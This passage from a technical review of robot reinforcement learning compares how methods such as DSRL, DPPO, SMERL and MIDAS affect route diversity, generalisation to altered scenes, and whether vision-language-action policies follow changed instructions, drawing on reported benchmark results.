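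*Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (Simsir and Oguz, 2026) compares DSRL with a new method, LP-DS, on a simulated task in which an arm must pass between obstacles to reach a goal. After 50,000 steps of practice, DSRL followed a single dominant path. LP-DS adds a shift to the random noise instead of replacing it, as DSRL does, and limits the average squared size of that shift to a value $\delta$. With $\delta$ at 0.01, the arm still used a wide range of routes. At 0.05 it used several, and at 0.3 it concentrated on a narrow band. Looser limits therefore reduced variety, but they improved final performance.

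The obstacle comparison did not include DPPO, but in a simpler task with four equally good goals, DPPO used only some of them and DSRL used one. Simsir and Oguz also measured entropy, or how widely a simulated hand varied its actions, in a pen-turning task. Entropy fell under DSRL, fell less under LP-DS, and stayed close to its original level under DPPO. However, this measure also includes small random variations around one route, so it doesn't show how many routes DPPO kept.

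Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, counted the routes directly. They rebuilt the same obstacle task, which has 24 possible routes, trained a diffusion policy on 1,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, and then applied each RL method. They ran 1,024 test attempts for each of three training runs and counted a route as kept if the robot succeeded on it at least 80% of the time.

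| Policy | Overall success | Routes kept, of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94% | 20 |
| DPPO, retraining 2 noise-removal steps | 100% | 6.3 |
| DPPO, retraining 10 noise-removal steps | 100% | 1 |
| DSRL | 100% | 2 |
| Residual correction | 98% | 1 |

The success rate rose by a few percentage points, but the policy stopped using most of the routes. Longhini and colleagues suggest that this happened because training favoured shorter routes. That fits the calculation above, in which ten extra steps shifted the odds heavily.

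Other tasks gave different results. When the arm could reach a target from either side of a bar, every method kept using both sides and raised success from 32% to at least 93%. When it had to stand a peg upright, both versions of DPPO and the residual method came to rely almost entirely on one end of the peg. DSRL kept using both ends but succeeded only 78% of the time. In a navigation task with four goals, Longhini and colleagues rotated the rewarded goals away from where the demonstrations had led. The residual method still reached all four after a small rotation, but only two after a larger one. Collapse therefore depends on the method and its settings, on how evenly the task rewards its alternatives, and on how far the reward departs from the demonstrations.

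A policy can also come to favour one way of acting without any reward. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) tested ordinary diffusion policies that had learned by imitation from demonstrations covering the options evenly. On a simulated pushing task, the policy still took its favoured option in 97.6% of attempts. On a shoe-placing task, it used only three of the four options. In two tasks where a real humanoid robot could have used either arm, it used the same arm in every test of a given task. A robot that always comes in from the left after RL may therefore have done so before RL began. To see what RL changed, the robot should be compared with the imitation policy it started from rather than with the demonstrations.

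### When one motion is a fault

A single repeated motion is often best for factory work. The conventional robots that OSHA describes repeat one stored path by design. Workers can learn where the arm will be, an engineer can check one path for collisions, and a change in the motion is easy to notice as a sign of wear or failure. If the robot used twenty routes, an engineer would have to check them all, and most would be slower.

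A policy that favours one route can still adjust its trajectory. HIL-SERL's memory-card policy converged on the slot from many starting positions and corrected itself along the way. A robot like that can cope with small disturbances even if it always approaches from the same side.

Having only one route becomes a fault when something, such as the coffee mug on the left, blocks it and another route is free. The robot must keep both approaches and also choose the free one. A policy that picks a side at random will hit the mug half the time. Over three attempts, it has a seven in eight chance of choosing the free side at least once, but the first collision may break the mug. The alternatives are therefore useful if the robot can recognise the blockage or tolerate failed attempts. If it can do neither, stopping and calling a person may be better.

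### Keeping other ways of acting

Some of the strongest evidence for keeping alternatives comes from damaged robots. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports on a six-legged robot that learned thousands of ways to walk before it was damaged. Each gait was described by six values, the share of time that each leg spent on the ground. A search in simulation tried millions of behaviours, looking for the fastest gait for each combination of these values. The resulting map, or behaviour repertoire, held about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.

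When the robot's speed dropped, it searched for a better gait without needing to work out what had broken. It tried a promising gait from the map, measured the result, and revised its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relied on a missing leg failed, for example, the robot also lowered its speed estimates for other gaits that used the leg heavily. It stopped searching once a gait reached at least 90% of the highest speed the robot then predicted for any gait.

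Cully and colleagues damaged the robot in four ways, from shortening one leg to removing two. The standard gait had moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second, but it moved the damaged robot at 0.03 to 0.05. The robot then found gaits with median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24, and finding one took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. They also tested an arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin, under 14 kinds of joint damage. The arm usually adapted in under 30 seconds and fewer than ten trials.

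These results show that stored alternatives can quickly restore a lost ability, though walking and dropping a ball tolerate errors that plugging in a charger would not. The method also needs a simulator accurate enough to predict which behaviours are worth trying. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) reports that later systems still used a map computed in advance, and that one of them, RTE, built its map with the same kind of search.

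Maximum-entropy RL takes a different approach and puts variety into the objective. At every step, it adds a bonus for the randomness of the policy:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big( r_t + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \big)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the policy's choice of action, which is zero when it always takes the same one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the optimal policy gives equal probability to actions with the same expected return, and exponentially less to worse ones. Paths A and B would therefore end up at 50% each, whatever their starting probabilities. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, turned this objective into a practical method, SAC, and used it on a real four-legged robot and a robot hand. *Maximum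 Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proved that the objective also protects against a limited set of changes in the reward and in how the environment responds.

The entropy bonus may not preserve different routes. A policy can earn it by varying its movements slightly along one path. With a small $\alpha$, a slight difference in return also outweighs the bonus, as it does a weak KL anchor. When Longhini and colleagues added an entropy bonus to DSRL for a simulated four-legged robot that could walk to any of four goals, the robot still went to only one.

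Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, had already found something similar. They trained SAC to move a point across an empty square, and nearly all of its paths followed the same straight line. Their alternative, SMERL, gives the policy an extra input $z$, a code drawn at random at the start of each attempt and then held fixed. A second network, the discriminator $q$, tries to identify the code from the states that the robot visits. The policy receives a bonus for making this easy:

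$$\tilde{r} = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

With five equally likely codes, the bonus is zero if the discriminator does no better than chance and about 1.6 if it identifies the code with certainty. The policy can therefore increase the bonus by behaving recognisably differently for each code, but not by wobbling at random. SMERL adds the bonus only when the ordinary return is within a set margin of the best known, so the robot can't gain it by behaving differently but doing the task badly.

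The margin also determines which changes the robot should be able to handle. Kumar and colleagues prove their result for new environments where the best solution was already nearly optimal in training and produces the same motion in both settings. This includes a mug on the left if the right-hand approach takes only slightly longer, but not a new connector that needs a different motion.

Kumar and colleagues tested SMERL on three simulated walking and running robots, using obstacles, sudden forces on a joint and motor failures. The robot tried each of its five behaviours once under the new conditions and kept the best. SMERL did at least as well as SAC in these comparisons, though every method failed when the disturbance was large enough. In one series of force tests, the behaviour that scored worst under the training conditions scored best of the five at forces of 500 and 700 units, though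 it was worst again at 900. Keeping only the behaviour with the highest training score would have discarded it. The researchers also caution that several behaviours can make a robot less predictable, especially if the reward leaves out something that matters.

Longhini and colleagues applied the same kind of bonus to diffusion policies in 2026. Their method first uses the bonus alone to find distinct behaviours that the imitation policy already contains, then adds the task reward. In the obstacle task, DSRL kept 10 routes with the bonus instead of 2, DPPO kept 9.7 instead of 6.3, and the residual method kept 7.3 instead of 1. Success stayed at 94% or above, but no method kept more than half of the original 20 routes. The bonus lowered success more in a simulated kitchen, where a robot had to complete three of four chores in any order. DSRL alone succeeded 99% of the time but reliably completed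 only one of the 24 possible sequences. With the bonus, it averaged 2.3 sequences, and its success rate fell to 82%.

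## Success inside and outside the practised conditions

A robot that keeps several routes to a socket may still have learned them only for the socket it practised on. If someone moves the power strip, the robot needs movements that nobody has demonstrated or rewarded there. RL can help, but the experiments suggest that the range of training situations matters more.

### What the reward leaves undecided

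One large family of RL methods changes the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction of the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d_\pi(s) \sum_a Q(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ measures how often the current policy visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. A state that the robot never visits has zero weight in the sum. RL Token and similar methods average over stored experience instead, but situations missing from the store don't affect that average either. Two policies that act identically in every state the robot has visited therefore have the same return, even if they would act differently elsewhere.

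A network produces an output for any input, so the robot will still do something in a new situation. To see what, suppose the socket sits $x$ millimetres to one side of its usual place, and the policy aims the plug at

$$g(x) = a + b\,x$$

With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ the policy follows the socket exactly, and with $b = 0$ its aim does not change when the socket moves. Suppose the plug goes in if the aim is within 1 mm. If $x$ is 0 in every attempt, training on the reward keeps $a$ close to 0, but $b$ has no effect on the aim and keeps the value it had before practice. If the socket moves a little during practice, training also restricts $b$, but only to values that keep the aim within 1 mm for those small movements.

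| Socket movement during practice | Values of $b$ that always succeed (with $a = 0$) | Largest miss if the socket later moves 50 mm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | No limit |
| Up to 2 mm | 0.5 to 1.5 | 25 mm |
| Up to 10 mm | 0.9 to 1.1 | 5 mm |
| Up to 50 mm | 0.98 to 1.02 | 1 mm |

A policy in the second row can have a perfect record over thousands of attempts and still miss by 25 mm. Imitation has the same problem, because demonstrations at a single socket position don't determine $b$ either. But in a real network, the weights affect many situations at once, so practice in one place can improve or worsen what the robot does in another. The effect depends largely on the network that training started from and on how similarly that network represents the practised and new scenes.

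Researchers noticed the problem early in the use of neural networks for RL. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) found that training on the usual simulated movement tasks produced policies that worked only around one trajectory. Training from more varied starting states let the simulated robots recover from large disturbances. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on sets of mazes and found that agents with perfect training scores could perform very differently on new mazes, so researchers couldn't tell from the training score alone which agents had learned to solve mazes in general.

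### From one demonstration to 91% success

A more recent experiment shows what RL adds and what it leaves unchanged. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) gave a robot one demonstration of a task and then let it practise alone. They used LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated multi-step tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. Without further training, the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ never succeeded at any of the ten.

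Their method, MIDAS, first trains the VLA to imitate the single demonstration. It then freezes the VLA and trains a small actor and critic to adjust the action chunks the VLA proposes, much as RL Token does. As in RECAP, the robot gets a negative reward at every decision until it succeeds.

To improve the actor, the program samples 16 chunks from it, adds the VLA's own proposal, and keeps the eight that the critic scores highest. It adjusts these eight in small steps to raise their scores further, then trains the actor to output the best result. RL Token penalises the actor throughout training for straying from the VLA's proposal, whereas MIDAS trains the actor to reproduce the proposals only at the start and then lets it deviate. Early on, sometimes only 2% to 5% of attempts succeed, so the program draws a fifth of each training batch from successful attempts alone.

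Average success on the ten tasks rose from 33.5% after imitation to 91.2% after RL. When Kowshik and colleagues skipped the demonstration and relied on practice alone, success stayed at 0% throughout. A policy that repeatedly retrained on its own successful attempts reached only 39.0%, and DSRL, which selects among movements the VLA can already produce, stayed at 33.5%. In one task, the researchers examined a decisive moment and found that the action MIDAS had learned through RL lay far outside the range of the imitation policy's actions there.

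The method also worked on a real two-armed robot, after five to six hours and about 350 attempts per task. Success at putting a knife and a donut on a plate rose from 27% to 80%, and success at sorting two blocks into containers rose from 40% to 67%. Each figure is based on 15 test attempts.

### The same policies in altered scenes

Kowshik and colleagues then changed the simulated scenes, mostly with alterations from LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the benchmark. Not every alteration makes sense for every task, so the rows below cover different sets of tasks. Each policy made 50 attempts per task, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment three times.

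| Change | Tasks | Before RL: usual scene | Before RL: changed | After RL: usual scene | After RL: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction reworded | 10 | 33.5% | 34.7% | 91.2% | 90.2% |
| Object's colour, texture or size | 5 | 38.9% | 31.3% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| Object's shape | 4 | 25.8% | 6.3% | 92.5% | 29.0% |
| Two objects' positions swapped | 5 | 38.9% | 0% | 88.7% | 0% |
| Different kind of object | 1 | 37.3% | 0% | 98.7% | 2.0% |

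The policy scored 0% on all five tasks with swapped objects both before and after RL, so RL neither created this brittleness nor repaired it. In the usual layout, RL more than doubled the success rate, to 88.7%.

The starting policy already scored zero on swapped layouts, so RL couldn't lower its score. RL might still harm a policy that could initially handle swapped objects. Testing this would require a starting policy with some success on swapped layouts, perhaps one trained on demonstrations of both the original and swapped layouts.

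Success with changed shapes varied widely between tasks. The trained policy put a different bowl in a drawer 90.7% of the time, down from 98.7% with the original bowl. With a different mug, success at putting it in the microwave fell from 89.3% to 20.7%, and on two tasks with groceries success fell to below 3%. Kowshik and colleagues attribute the variation to whether the robot's old grip fits the new shape. The policy before RL followed the same pattern. It kept about a quarter of its usual success across the four tasks, compared with just under a third after RL. The drop in percentage points was much larger after RL, mainly because the trained policy started with a higher success rate.

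Changing colours or the wording of instructions did little harm, either before or after RL. Kowshik and colleagues attribute this to the VLA's earlier training on varied images and text, which the small actor draws on through the frozen features. This explanation is plausible for colour, but the wording test is weaker evidence because every reworded instruction asked for the same task, so a policy that ignored the instruction would also have passed.

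### How far an object can move

To test smaller changes than swapping two objects, Kowshik and colleagues moved the objects in three of the tasks by random distances up to a set limit and turned them slightly. They also tested a policy trained without RL, by imitating all 50 human demonstrations of the task.

| Objects moved by up to | One demonstration | One demonstration, then RL | 50 demonstrations, no RL |
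|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 10.4% | 63.6% | 79.3% |
| 10 cm | 6.4% | 35.6% | 63.3% |
| 20 cm | 2.2% | 14.2% | 24.7% |

RL improved success at every distance. The gain at 5 cm was over 50 percentage points, which a policy that had only memorised one motion would not have achieved. But success fell quickly as objects moved further, from an average of about 86% on these tasks in the usual positions to 14% in the widest test. The true decline with distance is probably steeper, because the program drew positions evenly from a circle, so an object moved less than 10 cm in roughly a quarter of the draws for the 20 cm test.

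Training on 50 demonstrations worked better on average than RL from one demonstration, but not on every task. For the bowl and drawer, RL had a higher success rate at all three distances, with 88.7% against 59.3% at 5 cm. The 50 demonstrations were clearly better on the other two tasks. With two moka pots moved by up to 10 cm, for example, the success rate was 76.0% with the 50 demonstrations and 22.7% with RL.

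To test whether the difference arose because MIDAS's small actor generalises worse than a full VLA, Kowshik and colleagues recorded 50 successful attempts by the RL policy and trained the VLA to imitate those instead of the human recordings. The network, training method and number of recordings were the same as for the VLA trained on human recordings, and only the content of the recordings differed. The new policy did even worse on moved objects than the RL policy it had copied. When the researchers plotted the states in both sets of recordings, the human demonstrations covered a much broader region than the robot's successes.

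The robot's narrow range of success may be due to starting from one demonstration, or to RL then reducing its behaviour to a few efficient motions, as in the obstacle task, where training with most methods eliminated nearly all of the policy's routes. Applying RL to the policy trained on 50 demonstrations would help separate these explanations, but the comparison did not include this test.

### When RL copes better than imitation

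*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more favourable result for RL. The researchers trained OpenVLA, an open VLA with about seven billion parameters, to pick up an object and put it on a plate in simulation. They varied the practice from the start. Each attempt used one of 16 objects and one of 16 table surfaces, with the object and plate placed at random within a rectangle.

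The imitation policy was trained on demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that calculates a path for the arm. It used about 16,000 demonstrations because more data stopped helping at that point. The RL policy started with 140 demonstrations and was then trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. It received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it.

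| Test condition | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Unfamiliar table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Strong image disturbance | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| Unfamiliar object | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| Reworded instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% |
| Object and plate outside the practised area | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Arm starts in an unfamiliar pose | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object jumps to a new place during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |

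RL scored higher than imitation in every row, including under training conditions. Dividing each policy's scores by its own training-condition score therefore gives a fairer idea of robustness. On an unfamiliar table, imitation kept 92% of its success and RL kept 90%, so RL gave no extra protection against that visual change. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, imitation kept 43% and RL kept 85%. When the object suddenly changed position, the figures were 37% and 79%.

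The largest differences thus appeared where the robot had to correct its movement. The planner's recordings contained few failed grasps to recover from, whereas the RL policy had practised recovering from its own. When Liu and colleagues plotted both sets of training movements, those from RL reached more of the workspace and used more gripper orientations, while the demonstrations clustered around the planner's paths.

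In MIDAS, by contrast, the human demonstrations covered more states than the robot's attempts. In both studies, the policy trained on data covering more states coped better with moved objects. RL can supply that coverage if practice is varied and the robot makes and corrects mistakes, but it supplies less if every attempt starts from nearly the same scene and follows nearly the same path.

The comparison also favours RL somewhat. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that planned demonstrations may lack the variety that arises when a person demonstrating by remote control makes errors and corrects them. They tested only in simulation, and only on picking and placing, where an error of a few millimetres matters less than it does when inserting a plug.

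### The carrot on the conveyor

Some evidence also comes from real robots. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained $\pi_{0.5}$ to pick a carrot off a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. The policy first imitated 20 demonstrations. The robot then made 50 attempts, which the program used to train a reward model that estimates the chance of eventual success from recent camera images. After a round of RL on those attempts, the robot made another 50, and the program updated both the reward model and the policy.

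With the carrot in familiar positions, the imitation policy succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, and after two rounds it succeeded in all 25. In unfamiliar positions, where the carrot lay further away or at a new angle, successes rose from 8 of 25 to 17 of 25. On a second task, placing one shuttlecock on top of another, the robot never succeeded at first when the shuttlecock was further away than usual, but succeeded in 7 of 10 trials after RL. With an unfamiliar colour, it succeeded in 9 of 10 trials both before and after RL.

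A test under familiar conditions would have shown almost none of the improvement on the conveyor. Nor would it have shown a loss of the same size, because the score would have been 24 or 25 out of 25 in either case.

Each setting had too few trials to interpret on its own. With the carrot far away, for instance, the robot succeeded in one of five trials before RL, none after the first round, and all five after the second. Part of the gain came from updating the reward model. When Wu and colleagues used the same 100 attempts but trained the reward model only once, the policy succeeded in 12 of the 25 unfamiliar trials.

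Wu and colleagues created the "unfamiliar" settings by varying the objects' position, distance, rotation and appearance. The larger uncertainty is whether the 100 practice attempts included the far-away or rotated carrots, which they do not specify. If they did, the robot learned those positions by practising them. If not, RL on familiar positions improved its reach in new ones, which would be a stronger result. Either way, RL on this real robot did not make the policy more brittle.

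### Widening the range step by step

If coverage is what matters, starting practice from more varied situations should help, but the robot needs some successes to learn from. A policy that succeeds in 2% of attempts with an object 20 cm away will collect almost only failures there.

Kowshik and colleagues therefore widened the range in stages, an approach called a curriculum. They took policies already trained with MIDAS and continued practice with the objects moved by up to 5 cm. Once a policy succeeded in more than 60% of test attempts, they raised the limit to 10 cm and then to 20 cm. The robot received no new demonstrations. They tried this on two tasks and left out the bowl task, which already passed 60% at 10 cm.

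| Task and distance | RL | RL with curriculum | 50 demonstrations, no RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moka pots, up to 5 cm | 49.3% | 70.0% | 84.0% |
| Two moka pots, up to 10 cm | 22.7% | 75.3% | 76.0% |
| Soup and tomato sauce, up to 5 cm | 52.7% | 68.7% | 94.7% |
| Soup and tomato sauce, up to 10 cm | 14.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |

At 10 cm, the curriculum closed almost the entire gap for the moka pots, raising success from 22.7% to 75.3%. For the groceries, it doubled success to 28.7%, which still left a large gap and was well below the threshold for moving on to 20 cm. The curriculum policies also practised for longer, and the comparison doesn't include a policy that spent the same extra time on the original positions. But longer practice in those positions seems unlikely to explain so large an improvement for the moka pots in new ones.

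A curriculum extends what the policy can already do. A pot 10 cm away needs much the same grasp as one 5 cm away, so the policy occasionally succeeds and improves from there. Kowshik and colleagues caution that a curriculum can't teach a behaviour that the starting policy never produces. For example, if a new connector has to go in upside down, moving the old one further away will not teach the robot to turn it over.

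### Starting from everywhere

In simulation, designers can even start attempts in the middle of a task. *AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 20 assembly tasks on a test board from NIST, the US standards institute. The tasks include inserting pegs and electrical connectors, meshing gears and threading nuts. Some parts are only 4 mm across, and some fit with no clearance.

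A simulated arm learned all 20 tasks with one policy and no demonstrations. It earned a reward of 1 when a part came within 1 mm of its final position, minus a small penalty for large or forceful movements. A random policy starting with a loose part on the table would almost never earn that reward, so the researchers built a bank of starting states in which the part might lie upside down, sit in the gripper, hover near its hole or be partly assembled. Even a clumsy policy sometimes succeeds from a nearly finished assembly. Once it does so reliably, starting states slightly further back lead to states it can already handle, so it gradually learns to succeed from starts further from the goal.

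To decide where to practise, the program tracks the recent success rate $\hat{p}_i$ from each starting state $i$ and chooses that state with probability

$$q_i \propto \varepsilon + \sqrt{\hat{p}_i\,(1 - \hat{p}_i)}$$

The square root is largest, at 0.5, when the policy succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.3 at 90% success, 0.1 at 99%, and zero when the policy always or never succeeds. Practice therefore concentrates on states where the policy succeeds about half the time, while the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the others in occasional use. MIDAS's curriculum serves the same purpose but uses three fixed distances and a pass mark instead of adjusting automatically.

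The shared policy reached 98.2% success across the 20 tasks. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate specialist for each task. The specialists failed almost every time on three of the most precise assemblies, which the shared policy solved. Varied practice thus raised success on individual tasks, although the benefit came from varied tasks as well as varied starting states. The shared policy also learned ways to handle awkward situations, such as pressing a connector against the board to turn it, or putting one down and gripping it again at a better angle.

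The 98.2% success rate was measured on the training tasks. It shows that one policy can master a very wide range of conditions, so fewer situations count as new, but it doesn't show how well the policy would handle a part outside the twenty used in training. The policy also received the exact surfaces of the part and its socket as sets of points in space, so it never had to find them in a camera image.

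A real robot can't easily copy this procedure. The simulation ran some 64,000 attempts in parallel and could place a half-threaded nut on its bolt instantly. At a workbench, somebody has to put the nut there, and Kowshik and colleagues identify such resets as a central constraint on practice with real hardware. HIL-SERL's random starting positions are an easier version of the procedure, because nobody has to move the socket. Changing the lighting, the connector or the clutter on the table still takes deliberate work, and designers can only vary what they think of. Simulated practice can also vary physical properties such as friction.

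## Repeating the trained motion when the object or instruction changes

Changing the object or the instruction may require the robot to do a different task, whereas moving a socket only changes where it has to reach. In several tests from 2025 and 2026, vision-language-action models (VLAs) often carried on with the task they had learned in that scene. Most of the policies tested had learned by imitation, so the results mainly show the effects of narrow training data. They apply to a policy trained with reinforcement learning (RL) only where its reward also reinforces ignoring the object or instruction.

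### How a scene can replace an instruction

Suppose a charger and an Ethernet cable lie on a table, and the instruction during training is always to plug in the charger. A policy can score perfectly by plugging in the charger whenever it sees this table, so using the instruction would not raise its score.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, prove this for imitation learning. Let $o$ be what the robot observes, including its own recent motion, and suppose that each $o$ in the training data comes with only one instruction, $g(o)$. For any policy $\pi$, one can define a second policy that disregards the instruction $\ell$ it receives and always acts as if it had received $g(o)$:

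$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, g(o))$$

In the training data $\ell$ always equals $g(o)$, so both policies give the demonstrators' actions the same probability:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \tilde{\pi}(a \mid o, \ell)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(a \mid o, \ell)\right]$$

Both policies would fit more demonstrations of the same kind equally well. Li and colleagues point to earlier evidence that deep networks tend to rely on the simplest cue that works, but the proof doesn't establish which of the two policies training will produce.

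In RL too, if practice always pairs a scene with one instruction, a policy that ignores the instruction earns the same return as one that follows it. This is why RL Token's actor could do without the instruction. But if half the attempts at the table were for the cable instead, a policy that ignored the instruction could succeed at most half the time. With ten equally common requests, it could succeed at most a tenth of the time.

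### Missing objects and random letters

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three VLAs trained by imitation on the LIBERO tasks: OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and its successor $\pi_{0.5}$. The original benchmark tests policies on the tasks they trained on, with objects shifted by barely visible amounts. When Zhou and colleagues removed the target object, the arm followed nearly the same path as before, towards where the object had been. When they put a can of alphabet soup where the salad dressing had been, the robot picked up the soup, although the instruction still named the dressing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot put the dressing in the basket as usual.

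The first two tests are a little unfair, since the robot had no correct object to pick up and had learned from demonstrations of completed tasks, not of stopping. The benchmark's main tests avoid this by keeping every task possible while changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the background. With the objects in new positions, the success rates of OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ fell from 82% or more in every group of tasks to zero or nearly zero. $\pi_{0.5}$ kept some of its success, but very unevenly. In the group of tasks that differ only in their goal, it averaged 38%, with four tasks at 88% or higher and six at zero.

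The scores for changed instructions were unreliable. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that LIBERO-PRO's released program took the instruction from the name of the task file, which still contained the original wording. The policy received the old instruction while the simulator checked for the new task, so even a policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. Chen and colleagues corrected it, retested $\pi_{0.5}$ and also tested GR00T N1.7, a more recent VLA from NVIDIA. The table shows the scores averaged over LIBERO's four ten-task groups.

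| What changed | $\pi_{0.5}$, Zhou and colleagues | $\pi_{0.5}$, corrected program | GR00T N1.7, corrected program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Objects' appearance | 96% | 87% | 77% |
| Objects' positions | 21% | 27% | 1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Task | 1% | 26% | 20% |
| Background | 53% | not tested | not tested |

The correction raised the average score of $\pi_{0.5}$ on changed tasks from almost nothing to about a quarter, still a severe drop from its score on the original tasks. It scored 53% in one group of changed tasks and between 11% and 21% in the other three. The new tasks were feasible, at least in the group that varies the objects, where a hand-written program that knew the objects' true positions completed 90 of 100 attempts and $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 11% of the time.

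The fault did not affect the tests with new positions, because those keep the original instruction. It may have affected the random-letter test. If Zhou and colleagues ran that test through the same program, the policy never received the letters. The MIDAS experiments with reworded instructions may also have been affected if they used the released program, though rewording also did little harm in the corrected tests.

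### The butter and the pear

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave policies an empty instruction in *LIBERO-Plus*, a separate benchmark. This made almost no difference to the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, on the group of tasks that vary the objects. Its success rate dropped considerably on long tasks, so it still used language there.

They then changed the goal. In a scene where the robot had learned to put alphabet soup in a basket, for example, they asked for another object on the table and changed the simulator's test of success to match. The success rate fell almost to zero. In recordings of the attempts, the robot picks up the soup when asked for butter and, in another scene, the butter when asked for tomato sauce.

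A low score alone can't explain why a robot fails when the object or instruction changes. *Language2Drive*, a 2026 study of VLAs that steer cars, notes that a model may distinguish two requests but be unable to carry out one of them. Explaining the failure therefore requires looking at what the robot does instead.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested a changed instruction in a simulated task where the robot puts a named fruit on a plate. The robot ran a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that had learned ten kinds of task by imitation, with 500 demonstrations of each. The prompt-swap test changed only the fruit named in the instruction, for instance from pear to peach. The robot reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. Its movements remained competent, so it had not simply failed to grasp an unfamiliar object.

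They also kept the instruction the same and swapped the positions of the target fruit and another object. The robot grasped the correct fruit in 3 of 18 episodes. It may have chosen correctly more often, because reaching for the right fruit but failing to grasp it counted as a failure. The training data included different prompts and objects, but across different scenes. A policy trained on such data does not need the instruction if the layout already indicates which fruit to pick.

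### Choosing the wrong job and doing it well

Chen and colleagues found that $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA, mostly repeated familiar behaviour when the scene or instruction changed, but it did not simply ignore its instruction and cameras and replay a fixed motion. They ran 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions and labelled what the robot did in each. It carried out the original task in 52% of trials and another task from its training in 15%. Including a few mixtures of familiar movements, the total was 69%, or 87% when changes that left the original movement valid were excluded. Across all trials, the robot did, or nearly did, what the change required in 27%, and its movement became incoherent in only 4%.

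The switches to other trained tasks show that the instruction did affect the robot. A new instruction could act as a label that triggered the most similar trained task, even when that task didn't fit the request. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) reaches a similar view by testing whether VLAs could change how they performed a task rather than which task they performed. All of them had difficulty, including models designed to follow instructions better, possibly because language served mainly to identify the task during training.

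The cameras also affected the robot's motion. When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 cm, the robot followed it. When they swapped two objects, it often went to the object now in the target's old place. In nine trials they did both, and each time the robot chose the wrong object but correctly adjusted its reach to that object's shifted position. Testing only small changes in position would therefore miss this fault.

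### New instructions during a task

The opening scene may allow several tasks, but the robot's movement soon shows which one is under way. The proof by Li and colleagues therefore predicts that a policy may follow its first instruction and then stop responding to new ones. They tested this with two LIBERO tasks that share a layout and ask for one of two identical bowls. $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ followed a new instruction in 80 of 80 trials when it came at the start, but in only 2 of 80 when it came 15 steps later, at least 20 steps before the gripper would close on a bowl.

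Another test supports the explanation more strongly, because an arm reaching for a bowl has shown which object it will move but not yet where it will put it. When Li and colleagues asked $\pi_{0.5}$ for a different object at step 40, it complied in 7 of 48 trials. When they changed only the destination, it complied in all 48 trials for changes up to that step. Compliance fell sharply when the change came at step 80, by which time the arm was carrying the bowl towards the old destination.

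In the case examined most closely, the instruction still reached the network. The part that generates actions gave it 92% of the attention it had given at the start, but the resulting movement contained only 13% of the required change of direction. Making the instruction more prominent at this stage helped little, and success never exceeded 11.2%.

Wormhole moves the arm to a position that successful attempts at the new task pass through, then returns control to the same policy. For $\pi_{0.5}$, this raised success after a late change of instruction from 1.2% to 93.1%. Returning the arm to its starting pose and beginning again reached 90.0%, so an operator could get most of the benefit from a restart. For a robot that must respond while moving, training on examples of switches raised success to 92.1%.

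### Making the instruction and scene matter

If narrow data causes the problem, only different data should reduce it. Chen and colleagues first tested this by using all of LIBERO's original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them, and success was still at least 34 percentage points lower with changed positions or tasks than in the usual scenes. They then added demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement. To create these, they mirrored a scene and the arm's path in the simulator, replayed the mirrored path, and kept the attempts that succeeded.

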